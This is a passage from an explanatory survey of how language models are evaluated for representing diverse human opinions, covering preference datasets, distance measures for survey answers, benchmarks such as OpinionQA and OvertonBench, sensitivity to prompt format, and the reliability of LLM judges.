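| SFT and DPO | 52% → 64% | 53% → 82% | 62% → 87% | 60% → 85% |
| SFT and GRPO | 50% → 55% | 59% → 79% | 50% → 64% | 62% → 88% |

A single model prompted for diversity outperformed 21 independently sampled models in every cell. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, shows the same pattern, except that prompt steering toward survival values fell from 49% to 43%. Zhang and colleagues summarize the fine-tuned results as around 70% to 90%, but the two models reached only 55% to 70% for secular-rational values. Both models were already close to the secular-rational end, so they had less room to move. The GRPO comparison is also uneven, because some of the negatively correlated runs used a weaker drift penalty. DPO used the same penalty within each pair of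 figures and still shows large gains.

GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the results. It agreed with hand labels on 86% of test comparisons for the secular-traditional dimension and 78% for the self-expression dimension. Zhang and colleagues argue that the judge's errors cannot explain why training on PRISM's answers failed, because the training didn't teach even the judge's own preferences. This is a good defense of the negative result, but they concede that their positive result is weaker because they showed improvement on only two value dimensions. Those dimensions are also broad. The judge's definition of self-expression covers individual autonomy, environmental protection and LGBTQ+ equality, which people don't always support together.

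### What a collector has to decide

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators, separate from the 15,000 survey participants. *PLURAL* (2026) introduces another multi-country dataset, uses Community Alignment as a baseline, and criticizes PRISM for lacking value diversity.

| | PRISM | PERSONA | Rushes | Community Alignment |
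|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | 1,500 crowdworkers | 1,586 synthetic Americans | 8,167 Xbox users | 3,603 annotators in five countries |
| What they saw | Answers from 21 models | A GPT-4 answer and its rewrite | Story options, filtered for similarity | Negatively correlated answers, plus a default one in the first turn |
| Overlap | Usually one person per prompt | Each rewrite made for one persona | Many players at the same decision | At least ten people on 2,582 prompts |
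| Reasons | After each conversation | None | None | For 44% of comparisons |

The people who take part in a study may not match its recruitment plan. Zhang and colleagues wanted annotators who resembled each country's users of generative AI, but only 8% of the Americans they recruited had no education beyond secondary school. Every annotator needed some English, and many over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers could still select a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, though not on education. Pew Research Center (2026) has the money to fix such gaps during recruitment, and in some years it recruited extra Hispanic, Black and Asian adults.

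Letting people write their own prompts shows what they care about, but then few of them judge the same prompt. Community Alignment uses both fixed prompts and prompts written by annotators, and each annotator starts with the fixed ones. A budget of 10,000 judgments covers 10,000 prompts once or 1,000 prompts ten times. Ten people are enough to tell near-consensus from a real split, but too few to measure the size of the split. If 60% of a population prefers answer A, a random sample of ten people will fail to show a majority for A 37% of the time.

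Reasons take time to write and check, and Community Alignment required annotators to give theirs in English so that the vendor could audit them. Reasons are most valuable on questions like the car-free city center, because a vote alone doesn't show whether someone chose the answer that keeps cars because they own a shop there or just because they found the other answer too long.

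## Comparing a model's survey answers with a population's

Researchers can test a model by asking it survey questions that a population has already answered. For each question, they find how often the model gives each answer and measure the gap between that distribution and the population's, then they average the gaps. A low average means that the model comes close to distributional pluralism for that population and those questions.

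The share of people who chose each survey answer is relatively easy to calculate. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, counts each respondent's choice as one vote and then applies the survey's demographic weights, which correct for groups the survey over- or underrepresents. It is harder to decide how to get the model's shares and how to measure the gap between them and the human shares, and either decision can change which model looks more representative.

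### Three distances

Suppose a survey asks residents how much traffic noise bothers them. Of those who reply, 54% choose "a great deal", 34% "a fair amount", 8% "not much" and 4% "not at all". Model 1 always answers "a great deal". Model 2 answers "a great deal" 54% of the time and "not at all" the other 46%.

Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is (0.46 + 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.46 for model 1 and (0 + 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.42 for model 2. Model 2 is closer because it matches the largest share exactly. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) also describes this distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. For model 2, that event is the answer "not at all", which has a probability of 0.46 for the model and 0.04 for the residents.

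That ranking seems wrong. Traffic noise bothers 88% of residents at least a fair amount, yet almost half of model 2's answers are at the opposite end of the scale. Total variation ignores the order of the options. Wasserstein distance takes it into account by multiplying the probability that has to move by how far it moves. On an ordered scale with N options, this equals the sum of the gaps between running totals:

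W = |H(1) − M(1)| + |H(2) − M(2)| + ... + |H(N−1) − M(N−1)|

Here H(k) is the share of people who chose one of the first k options, and M(k) is the same share for the model. The residents' running totals are 0.54, 0.88 and 0.96. Model 1's are all 1, so its distance is 0.46 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.62 steps. Model 2's are all 0.54, so its distance is 0 + 0.34 + 0.42 = 0.76 steps. Dividing by 3, the longest possible move, puts the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Model 1 scores 0.21 and model 2 scores 0.25, so model 1 is now closer.

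Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with the average of the two. If h is the human distribution, q the model's and m their average, then

Jensen-Shannon distance = √( ½ KL(h, m) + ½ KL(q, m) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also used in the drift penalty in RLHF, here with base-2 logarithms so that the result stays between 0 and 1. Model 1 also does better on this measure, by 0.53 to 0.60, but the measure does not depend on the order of the options. A gap counts more where one of the two shares is small, as with model 2's 46% against the residents' 4%.

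| | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein ÷ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: always "a great deal" | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Model 2: 54% "a great deal", 46% "not at all" | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 25% for every option | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The model in the last row has no information about the residents, yet it scores better than both of the others on two of the three measures. A distance therefore means little unless researchers also report what an uninformed guess would score.

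Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) argue for Wasserstein distance in *WorldValuesBench* because it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone answers 1 on a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 2 is much better than one that always answers 10, but measures that ignore order score them equally. However, Wasserstein distance requires a distance between the options. Researchers usually treat all steps as equal, which is tolerable for a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all" but meaningless for a question about which policy would best reduce inequality. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Wasserstein distance, Jensen-Shannon distance and their average rather than relying on Wasserstein distance alone.

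### The first three benchmarks

Three datasets established the method, and later studies still take their questions from them.

| | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA | WorldValuesBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Source | Pew's American Trends Panel | Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey | World Values Survey |
| Questions | 1,498 | 2,556 | 239 |
| Human groups | 60 US demographic groups | Countries | Any combination of recorded traits |
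| Distance | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | Wasserstein |
| First models tested | Nine from OpenAI and AI21 Labs | One from Anthropic | Four, including GPT-3.5 Turbo |

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced OpinionQA in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave each model a question with lettered options, recorded the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. They left out refusals and compared them separately, because refusals have no position on an ordered scale. The score is 1 minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance, averaged over the questions, so a higher score means a closer match.

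All 60 demographic groups matched US opinion as a whole better than any of the nine models did. For most models, the mismatch was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models came closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. Every model matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Telling a model which group to answer for usually improved the match slightly but removed none of the disparities between groups. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and warn developers against optimizing for it indiscriminately, since a perfect match would include a population's racist views.

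In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used GlobalOpinionQA to test a single Anthropic model in three ways. Given the plain questions, it answered most like people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages. Asking it how someone from a given country would answer moved its answers toward that country's, but sometimes much too far. For example, about 31% of Russians say sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% when asked how a Russian would answer. With that prompt, it chose "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% of Russians.

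WorldValuesBench has more than 20 million examples that pair individual respondents' traits with their answers. Zhao and colleagues tested four models on 36 of the questions, telling each model a respondent's country, education and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. GPT-3.5 Turbo came within a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 of the human distribution on 75% of the questions, and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, did so on 72.2%. Two models with 7 billion parameters reached only 25% and 11.1%, worse than giving every option equal probability. The 0.2 threshold is lenient, because a model that always answers "a great deal" in the traffic noise example misses it by less than 0.01. At a threshold of 0.1, GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded on only a third of the questions and did better for urban people than for rural ones. The test used at most five respondents for each combination of continent, education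 and residence, so it provides little information about any single combination (a later section covers errors in small-group shares).

### Probabilities, samples and stated percentages

Santurkar and colleagues used option probabilities to estimate what share of a model's answers would go to each option. Researchers can also collect many answers and count them, or ask the model to state the percentages. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared all three methods on 100 questions from each of OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and on a new survey about how likely people were to read each of 235 books. To collect many answers, the researchers had the model write 30 in a row within a single reply (e.g. "ABBBA...").

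The first experiment used a prompt that gave the probability of a biased coin landing heads and asked a model to simulate a flip. The probabilities the model assigned to "H" and "T" were far from those in the prompt. Its sequences of 30 flips and its stated percentages were much closer to them.

The survey results followed the same pattern. The table gives the average total variation distance (lower is better) when the prompt named a group. Giving every option equal probability scores 0.363, and putting all the probability on the group's most common answer scores 0.712.

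| Model | Stated percentages | 30 answers in one reply | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Option probabilities did worse than an uninformed guess for every model for which they were available. Meister and colleagues conclude that earlier work, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, underestimated how well models can describe a group's opinions. They call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap. For Claude Opus, the distance from the human distribution was 44% larger when the model wrote out answers than when it stated percentages. Part of that gap is due to chance, because thirty answers drawn from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average, whereas correct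 percentages would have a distance of 0.

Stated percentages produce the best scores, but they don't measure distributional pluralism, which concerns how often a model gives each answer. A model could report the residents' 54/34/8/4 split perfectly and still say "a great deal" every time someone asks the question. The percentages are useful to a pollster who wants an estimate, but a chatbot user gets only one sampled answer, so the relevant evidence for that use is the option probabilities or repeated answers, even if they score poorly. For simulations, Meister and colleagues suggest having the model state the percentages and using an ordinary random number generator to draw the answers.

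They also asked people to guess the same distributions, except those from GlobalOpinionQA. GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204, better than people's 0.250. Meister and colleagues give this little weight, since people are known to be poor at guessing what their political opponents think, and nobody would base a social survey on such guesses. Every model except GPT-3.5 did better when shown the group's real answers to five similar questions than when given only the group's name. With only the name, the models exaggerated. When asked how likely they were to read a given book, their simulated Democrats answered "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats.

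A model that states accurate percentages might only be repeating a published survey. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) looked for signs of this after asking four models for country-level figures. The researchers checked for near-exact answers, which would suggest memorization, and altered or removed information in the prompts to see how the predictions changed. Studies that use well-known surveys need such checks, especially if the models were trained after the results came out.

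### Narrower answers after post-training

Mathematically, preference training should turn a modest majority in the training data into a near-certain answer, and survey tests have found such answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a 2022 model trained with human feedback, typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. Its approval of Joe Biden was over 99%, although Democrats were less united. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers had narrowed to the most common views of liberals and moderates. Someone who checked only the top answer would have judged the model highly representative of Democrats. In GlobalOpinionQA, the Anthropic model chose a strong economy over a good democracy 1.35% of the time, compared with 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians.

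Base models scored higher on OpinionQA than post-trained ones, but they may not have known more about opinion. For moderates, OpenAI's base models ada and davinci scored 0.822 and 0.792, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. Ada scored highest although it was far smaller and weaker than davinci. Weak models may score well because they spread their probability more evenly over the options, which limits their distance from any population on an ordered scale. With four options, the rescaled Wasserstein distance between an even spread and any population is at most 0.5. Durmus and colleagues also found that the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions their model's answers resembled. The evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that base models understand populations better. *Emulate or Estimate?* compares base and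 post-trained models directly and describes their strengths in simulating opinion as divergent.

For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dilemmas had an average of 32 verdicts each, with reasons. The researchers asked each of ten models for a verdict on each dilemma as many times as people had given one. They then measured the difference between the share of the model's verdicts and the share of people's verdicts that found the behavior acceptable. Because there are only two possible verdicts, this difference equals total variation distance.

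OpenAI's models were off by 0.25 on average and Anthropic's Claude models by 0.28. Pooling the verdicts of all ten models only reduced the error to 0.22. The models did well when nearly everyone agreed. On the most divisive dilemmas, the error for OpenAI's models rose to about 0.34. If people split 50/50, an error of that size means the model gives one verdict 84% of the time. On these dilemmas, a model that gave each verdict half the time would be off by at most 0.1, apart from random variation. Russo and colleagues add that these are presumably the cases where people most want advice.

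The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the reasons into 60 values and found that the ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, but the models relied on them far more often. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Prompting a model with values that people tend to raise on each topic improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%, which suggests that the models can produce a wider range of verdicts than they do by default.

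Two features of the design weaken the comparison. Reddit commenters are not a sample of any defined population, and the models judged different texts from the ones the commenters read, because Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts to hide their source. Readers of the two versions gave similar answers to questions about the main facts, but a neutral retelling could still change a verdict.

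Newer models still give a narrow range of answers, at least to simpler questions. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers in 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all replies. These were not survey questions, but the result may help explain why pooling ten models added so little variety in Russo and colleagues' study.

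### Where newer models stand

The exact scores from 2023 and 2024 are now of historical interest, and no common leaderboard has replaced them. Later studies use different questions, distance measures and prompts, so their results can't be combined into one trend.

More capable models seem to be better at predicting people's opinions. *SimBench* (2025), a large benchmark of group-level behavior, found a correlation of 0.939 between how well models simulate people and how well they score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge and reasoning test. Models did worst at simulating religious and ideological groups. Results also vary by country. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models consistently matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst.

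Tests of recent models as stand-ins for respondents are less encouraging. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, with the kind of checks psychologists apply to questionnaires, and found their answers plausible but not valid. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) describes a bias that would distort any survey about motives. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, among other models, by having them answer as 200 invented people.

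High scores can also mislead. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers to the World Values Survey matched percentages given by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model. Mongolia came second, although the prompt did not mention it. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so they resemble any fairly flat distribution. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave nearly the same middling answers for every country. A country with average opinions then appears well represented, even if the model cannot distinguish it from its neighbors.

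*Speak vs. Know* also points out that two similar distributions can have different most likely answers. If 51% of people choose A and the model gives A 49% of the time, the total variation distance is only 0.02, but the model has the wrong majority. Some researchers therefore score only the top answer. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, gave Llama 3.1 70B examples of a group's likely answers, which a base model had inferred without human labels. Llama then picked the group's most common answer on 71.7% of GlobalOpinionQA questions and 81.9% of OpinionQA questions. The gains were large for Turkey and Jordan and insignificant for Nigeria and Russia, and Brazil's score fell. Unlike a distance, a top-answer score doesn't distinguish a 51/49 split from a 99/1 split.

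Researchers have also begun training models directly on these survey distributions. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), for example, does this with OpinionQA. A later section covers this kind of training.

### Forced choices

These comparisons assume that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question reflects something stable about the model. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions and four answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of the 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten used prompts meant to force a choice, and only three went beyond repeating the same prompt to test whether wording or order affected the results.

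Röttger and colleagues first tested ten models without forcing them to choose an option. Four models never picked one, and even the most compliant model didn't pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that picked no option, models said they could not express an opinion in 95, presented arguments for both sides in 63, and refused outright in only 6. Under Overton pluralism, a model should give a balanced overview, but the test counts that as an invalid answer.

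The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The GPT-4 models still gave few or no valid answers. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A study that forces answers therefore partly measures how each model responds to pressure.

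Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the results. The compass places a respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state your opinion" on each proposition instead of asking how it "perceives" it, the model's position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a larger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. Across ten such paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, did so on 14.

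Finally, Röttger and colleagues asked these two models for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral 7B, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the other direction. This one-sided pattern suggests that the format itself makes models more likely to agree or disagree, whatever the topic. Free-text answers also varied, with GPT-3.5 taking both sides of 13 propositions depending on the writing task.

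### Option order and neutral answers

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the exercise with stronger models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They took 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with answers from 15 countries and either reversed the order of the options or asked for the option's text instead of its number, neither of which should matter. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking of the countries that a model most resembles could therefore depend on the order of the options.

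They found similar instability in a hiring task, where models compared 600 pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Asking the models for a reason before the rating changed the results significantly on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues also prompted the models to answer as people from particular countries. The distance between models and people averaged 6.14 times the distance between people of different countries. Optimizing the prompt with real survey answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's views than a model told to imitate that country. Part of this result probably comes from the method. GlobalOpinionQA records only national totals, and national averages lie close together, whereas the models had to pick whole-number answers. A citizen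 who picked one option per question would also differ somewhat from her country's average.

An earlier study claimed that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others, after making it choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same 11 countries and a four-point scale with no midpoint, and it again ranked them unequally. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that option in every comparison. The ranking therefore depends on the question format. GPT-4o may still be biased, because developers would train a model to answer "no preference", and a bias could still appear in a task that never mentions the comparison.

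### How much survives

Pollsters have known for decades that human answers also depend on wording and order. Röttger and colleagues accept this but consider models' answers much more unstable. Khan and colleagues tested only a few settings, and say their results do not make survey-based evaluation fundamentally invalid.

Broad findings seem to hold up better than detailed ones. Santurkar and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and shuffled options. An average over 1,498 questions can stay the same while many individual answers change. In Röttger and colleagues' test, both models stayed in the same quarter of the political compass under all ten paraphrases, though their exact positions moved a lot. So it is safer to claim that a model's answers lean liberal than that they match France better than Germany, or that the model supports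 a particular policy.

Newer models remain sensitive to the prompt. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Changing the prompt measurably affected the Wasserstein distance between the model's answer distribution and the human one in 17 of 24 comparisons, and on one question the direction of the change differed between models. Some changes improved predictions of individual respondents but moved the overall distribution further from the human one. A prompt tuned on one model and one measure may therefore not work for another model or measure.

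### Making the comparison more reliable

Most of the remedies involve asking the same question in several ways. A researcher can write perhaps ten paraphrases of the question and report the range of results as well as the average. She can also vary the order of the answer options. If they form a scale, she can list them forward and backward, which keeps the scale intact. Otherwise, she can shuffle them.

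The range across option orders matters because opposite errors can cancel in the average, just as they can in an average over groups. If a model picks whichever of two options comes first 80% of the time, each option averages 50% over the two orders, and the model would seem to match an evenly divided population. Reporting the 60-point difference between the orders would show that the model's answers depend on option order.

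Researchers should also offer a neutral option and count refusals and balanced replies separately, because forcing a choice can produce an opinion the model would not otherwise express. If they force a choice, publishing the exact prompt lets others see how strongly it pushed the model to choose.

Testing in several languages is worthwhile because a model may answer differently in Hindi than in English. The aim is to measure any difference, since changing the language does not reliably make a model's answers match those of the people who speak it. GlobalOpinionQA found no such match, and *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), which compared models with survey data from 92 countries, concludes that a model can be multilingual without being multicultural. Translations also need checking. Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the questions and native speakers verify them.

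Every result also needs baselines. Assigning equal probability to each option gives the score of a model that knows nothing about the group. A second baseline puts all the probability on the group's most common answer, as a model that stereotyped the group would. Another group's real answers are also useful. If a model told to answer for older residents matches their answers no better than younger residents' answers do, it has learned little that is specific to age. Khan and colleagues also recommend that researchers register their questions and analysis in advance, as social scientists do, so that they cannot pick the format that gives the most striking result.

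These steps don't show how a model handles the same issue when nobody has given it a list of options. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing a model the way people use it in a specific application and limiting claims to that setting. Evaluators of a city's planning assistant, for example, would ask it about traffic noise or car-free streets in ordinary language and read its answers. A survey score can indicate which topics to check this way, but someone still has to decide which residents' views appear in the free-text answers.

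## Scoring open-ended answers for the views they represent

When a resident asks a chatbot whether the city should close its center to cars, the reply is a few paragraphs, with no multiple-choice options to count. To score it, an evaluator needs a list of the views people hold and a rule for deciding whether the reply represents each one. Benchmarks for open-ended answers differ mainly in where the list comes from and who applies the rule.

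### Asking the people who hold each view

For OvertonBench, the list and the ratings both come from the public. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. They used 60 questions. Fifteen were political and came from an earlier study of slant in language models, and 45 came from PRISM and covered subjects such as religion, family and work. Each participant did three things for each of three questions:

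1. She wrote a short statement of her own view.
2. She read answers from eight models and rated how well each one represented her perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. She voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. It came from Polis, a tool for online deliberation, and it compares two people only on statements that both of them voted on. Each group counts as one view, and the number of groups varies from question to question. A model's answer covers a view if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4. For each question,

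coverage = number of views covered / number of views found

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all the questions, so a model scores 1 only if every group feels represented by every answer. A weighted version adds up the shares of participants who hold the covered views.

The algorithm found six views on whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Suppose an answer represents only two of them: that stricter laws would reduce violence, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5%. Its coverage is 2/6 = 0.33, and its weighted coverage is about 0.61 + 0.05 = 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores. The other seven models covered none of the views.

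In this design, people judge only how well an answer represents their own view, which is easier than judging pluralism as a whole. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), annotators compared two answers to a moral scenario and chose the one that better reflected pluralistic values. They often disagreed, so such votes are a weak basis for ranking models.

The table gives the OvertonBench results, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

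| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
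| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

A model that satisfied exactly one group per question would score 0.169. All the models score higher, so they represent more than one view on average. If that one group were always the largest, the weighted score would be 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scores higher than that. Models therefore often fail to satisfy even the most common view. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covers it raises the score to 0.69, or 0.77 when weighted, so almost a third of the views were missing from every model's answer.

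The ranking of the models is much less informative. In the first column, only Gemma differs significantly from the average. DeepSeek V3 comes last on the political questions and first on the PRISM questions, so a developer can't assume that a model with good coverage of family matters will also cover immigration well. These models are also at least a year and a half old.

### Views with a single holder

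About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm found an average of 9.6 views on the political questions and 7.1 on the others. Some of these views were each held by only one person. On gay conversion therapy, it found 13 views, and 82% of participants held one of the two that Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered. The published shares imply that 61 people took part, so 11 people held the other 11 views, one each. Claude's coverage on this question is 2/13 = 0.15, although most participants belonged to groups that felt represented. If one of those 11 people had rated the answer 4 instead of 3, the score would have risen by half, to 3/13.

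The weighted score is less sensitive to such ratings, but it also gives little credit for representing a real minority. Reporting both scores helps. Setting a minimum group size would help more, but it would exclude some rare views.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked the groups by comparing votes within and between them. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. This gap supports the grouping less than it appears to, because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes. The threshold of 4 matters less, since lowering it to as little as 3.6 left the top three models unchanged, although some of the others changed rank.

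OvertonBench also gives some evidence that coverage differs from neutrality. Seven of the models had slant scores from the earlier study, in which people compared pairs of answers for political bias, and models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41). With only seven models, however, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance more than a third of the time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while omitting minority views. The gun control question suggests another explanation. An answer can score well by satisfying a large group on one side, and people on the other side may reasonably call it slanted.

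### Predicting the ratings with a model

Recruiting 1,208 people for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, could predict the ratings. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written statement and her ratings of other models' answers to the same question, then asked it how she would rate a new answer. On the political questions, its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. The average of her other seven ratings was off by 0.70, so the judge added little to the human ratings.

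The main evidence for the automated version is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions, ranked all eight models again, and compared the new ranking with the original, repeating this for each model. Seven of the eight scores in each new ranking still came from people, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. Putting the eighth model in a random position would give an average correlation of about 0.84.

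Ranking the eight models by predicted score is a harder test, and the result has a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came seventh in the human ranking and first in Gemini's. Noise in the human ranking probably explains part of the mismatch, since most of the models' scores are close together, but the evidence still doesn't show that the judge can choose between similar models.

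The researchers used the judge to score three newer models without collecting new human ratings. Grok 4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro came last with 0.188. Human raters still need to confirm these scores. The method works only for questions that people have already answered, so a city wanting to test answers about car-free streets would have to recruit residents first.

### Credit for views that nobody holds

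A model can raise its coverage by listing every position it can think of. OvertonBench has no direct penalty for this, though participants may give a rambling answer lower ratings. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* adds one with its framework PluralEval, which measures two quantities:

- Recall is the share of people's views that appear in the model's answer.
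- Precision is the share of the model's views that match one that people expressed.

Suppose residents hold four views on car-free streets and a model lists five, of which three match. Recall is 3/4 = 0.75 and precision is 3/5 = 0.6. A second model lists 20 views, including all four of the residents'. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 4/20 = 0.2. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), combines the two and gives 0.67 for the first model and 0.33 for the second.

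PluralEval takes its list of views from about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. A pipeline groups the claims that express the same opinion and summarizes each group. The model under test receives one prompt asking for a set number of opinions, such as ten. PluralEval therefore measures whether a model can produce a range of views on request, while OvertonBench measures whether an ordinary answer contains them, so a model could do well on the first and badly on the second.

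The precision score depends on how complete the list of views is. If no one in a thread raised the problem of night-shift workers who need to drive, a model that mentions it loses precision, even if thousands of residents would agree. The list may also be skewed because Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring coverage of supported views separately from the validity of each view that a model adds. In the night-shift example, an evaluator could ask residents about the new argument before counting it as an error.

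*Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* estimates the space that human responses occupy from a sample of them, then finds which parts of that space a model's outputs reach. This method needs no list of views, so no one has to decide in advance what counts as one view, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that such estimates depend on the embedding model that turns texts into points in the space.

### Errors that judges make

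In PluralEval, an LLM judge decides whether an answer contains a given view. Two annotators checked 100 of its decisions, and it agreed with them 80% of the time. In most of the errors, the judge was too lenient, accepting a subtly different opinion on the same topic. This could favor vague answers. "Some people worry about access" could get credit for the views of disabled drivers, delivery firms and shop owners, while an answer that sets out one of these views precisely gets credit only for that one. The researchers told peer reviewers that the leniency does not affect comparisons because the judge is equally lenient toward every model, but that would follow only if all models were equally vague.

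Leniency is probably worst for unfamiliar views, which a judge can easily mistake for the nearest common one. Wu and Bodhwani also note that judges can bring in their own values, and suggest reporting disagreement between judges instead of hiding it in an average. When a reviewer asked whether people find answers with higher PluralEval scores more pluralistic, the researchers replied that this is hard to test because annotators would need to know all the views in the crowd. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each person only about their own view.

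*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models tell views apart, using 3,810 arguments for and against positions on 100 controversial topics. It takes the positions from Kialo, a debate website that arranges arguments as a tree of pros and cons, and expands the arguments with the more natural language of Reddit. Because the structure is known, the benchmark can check whether a model correctly counts and separates the views in a text. Models tended to find too many viewpoints. They also misread concessions, such as "closing the center will hurt some shops, but it is worth it", where the writer mentions one side and supports the other. A model with these weaknesses, used to judge open-ended answers, would overstate the range of views they cover.

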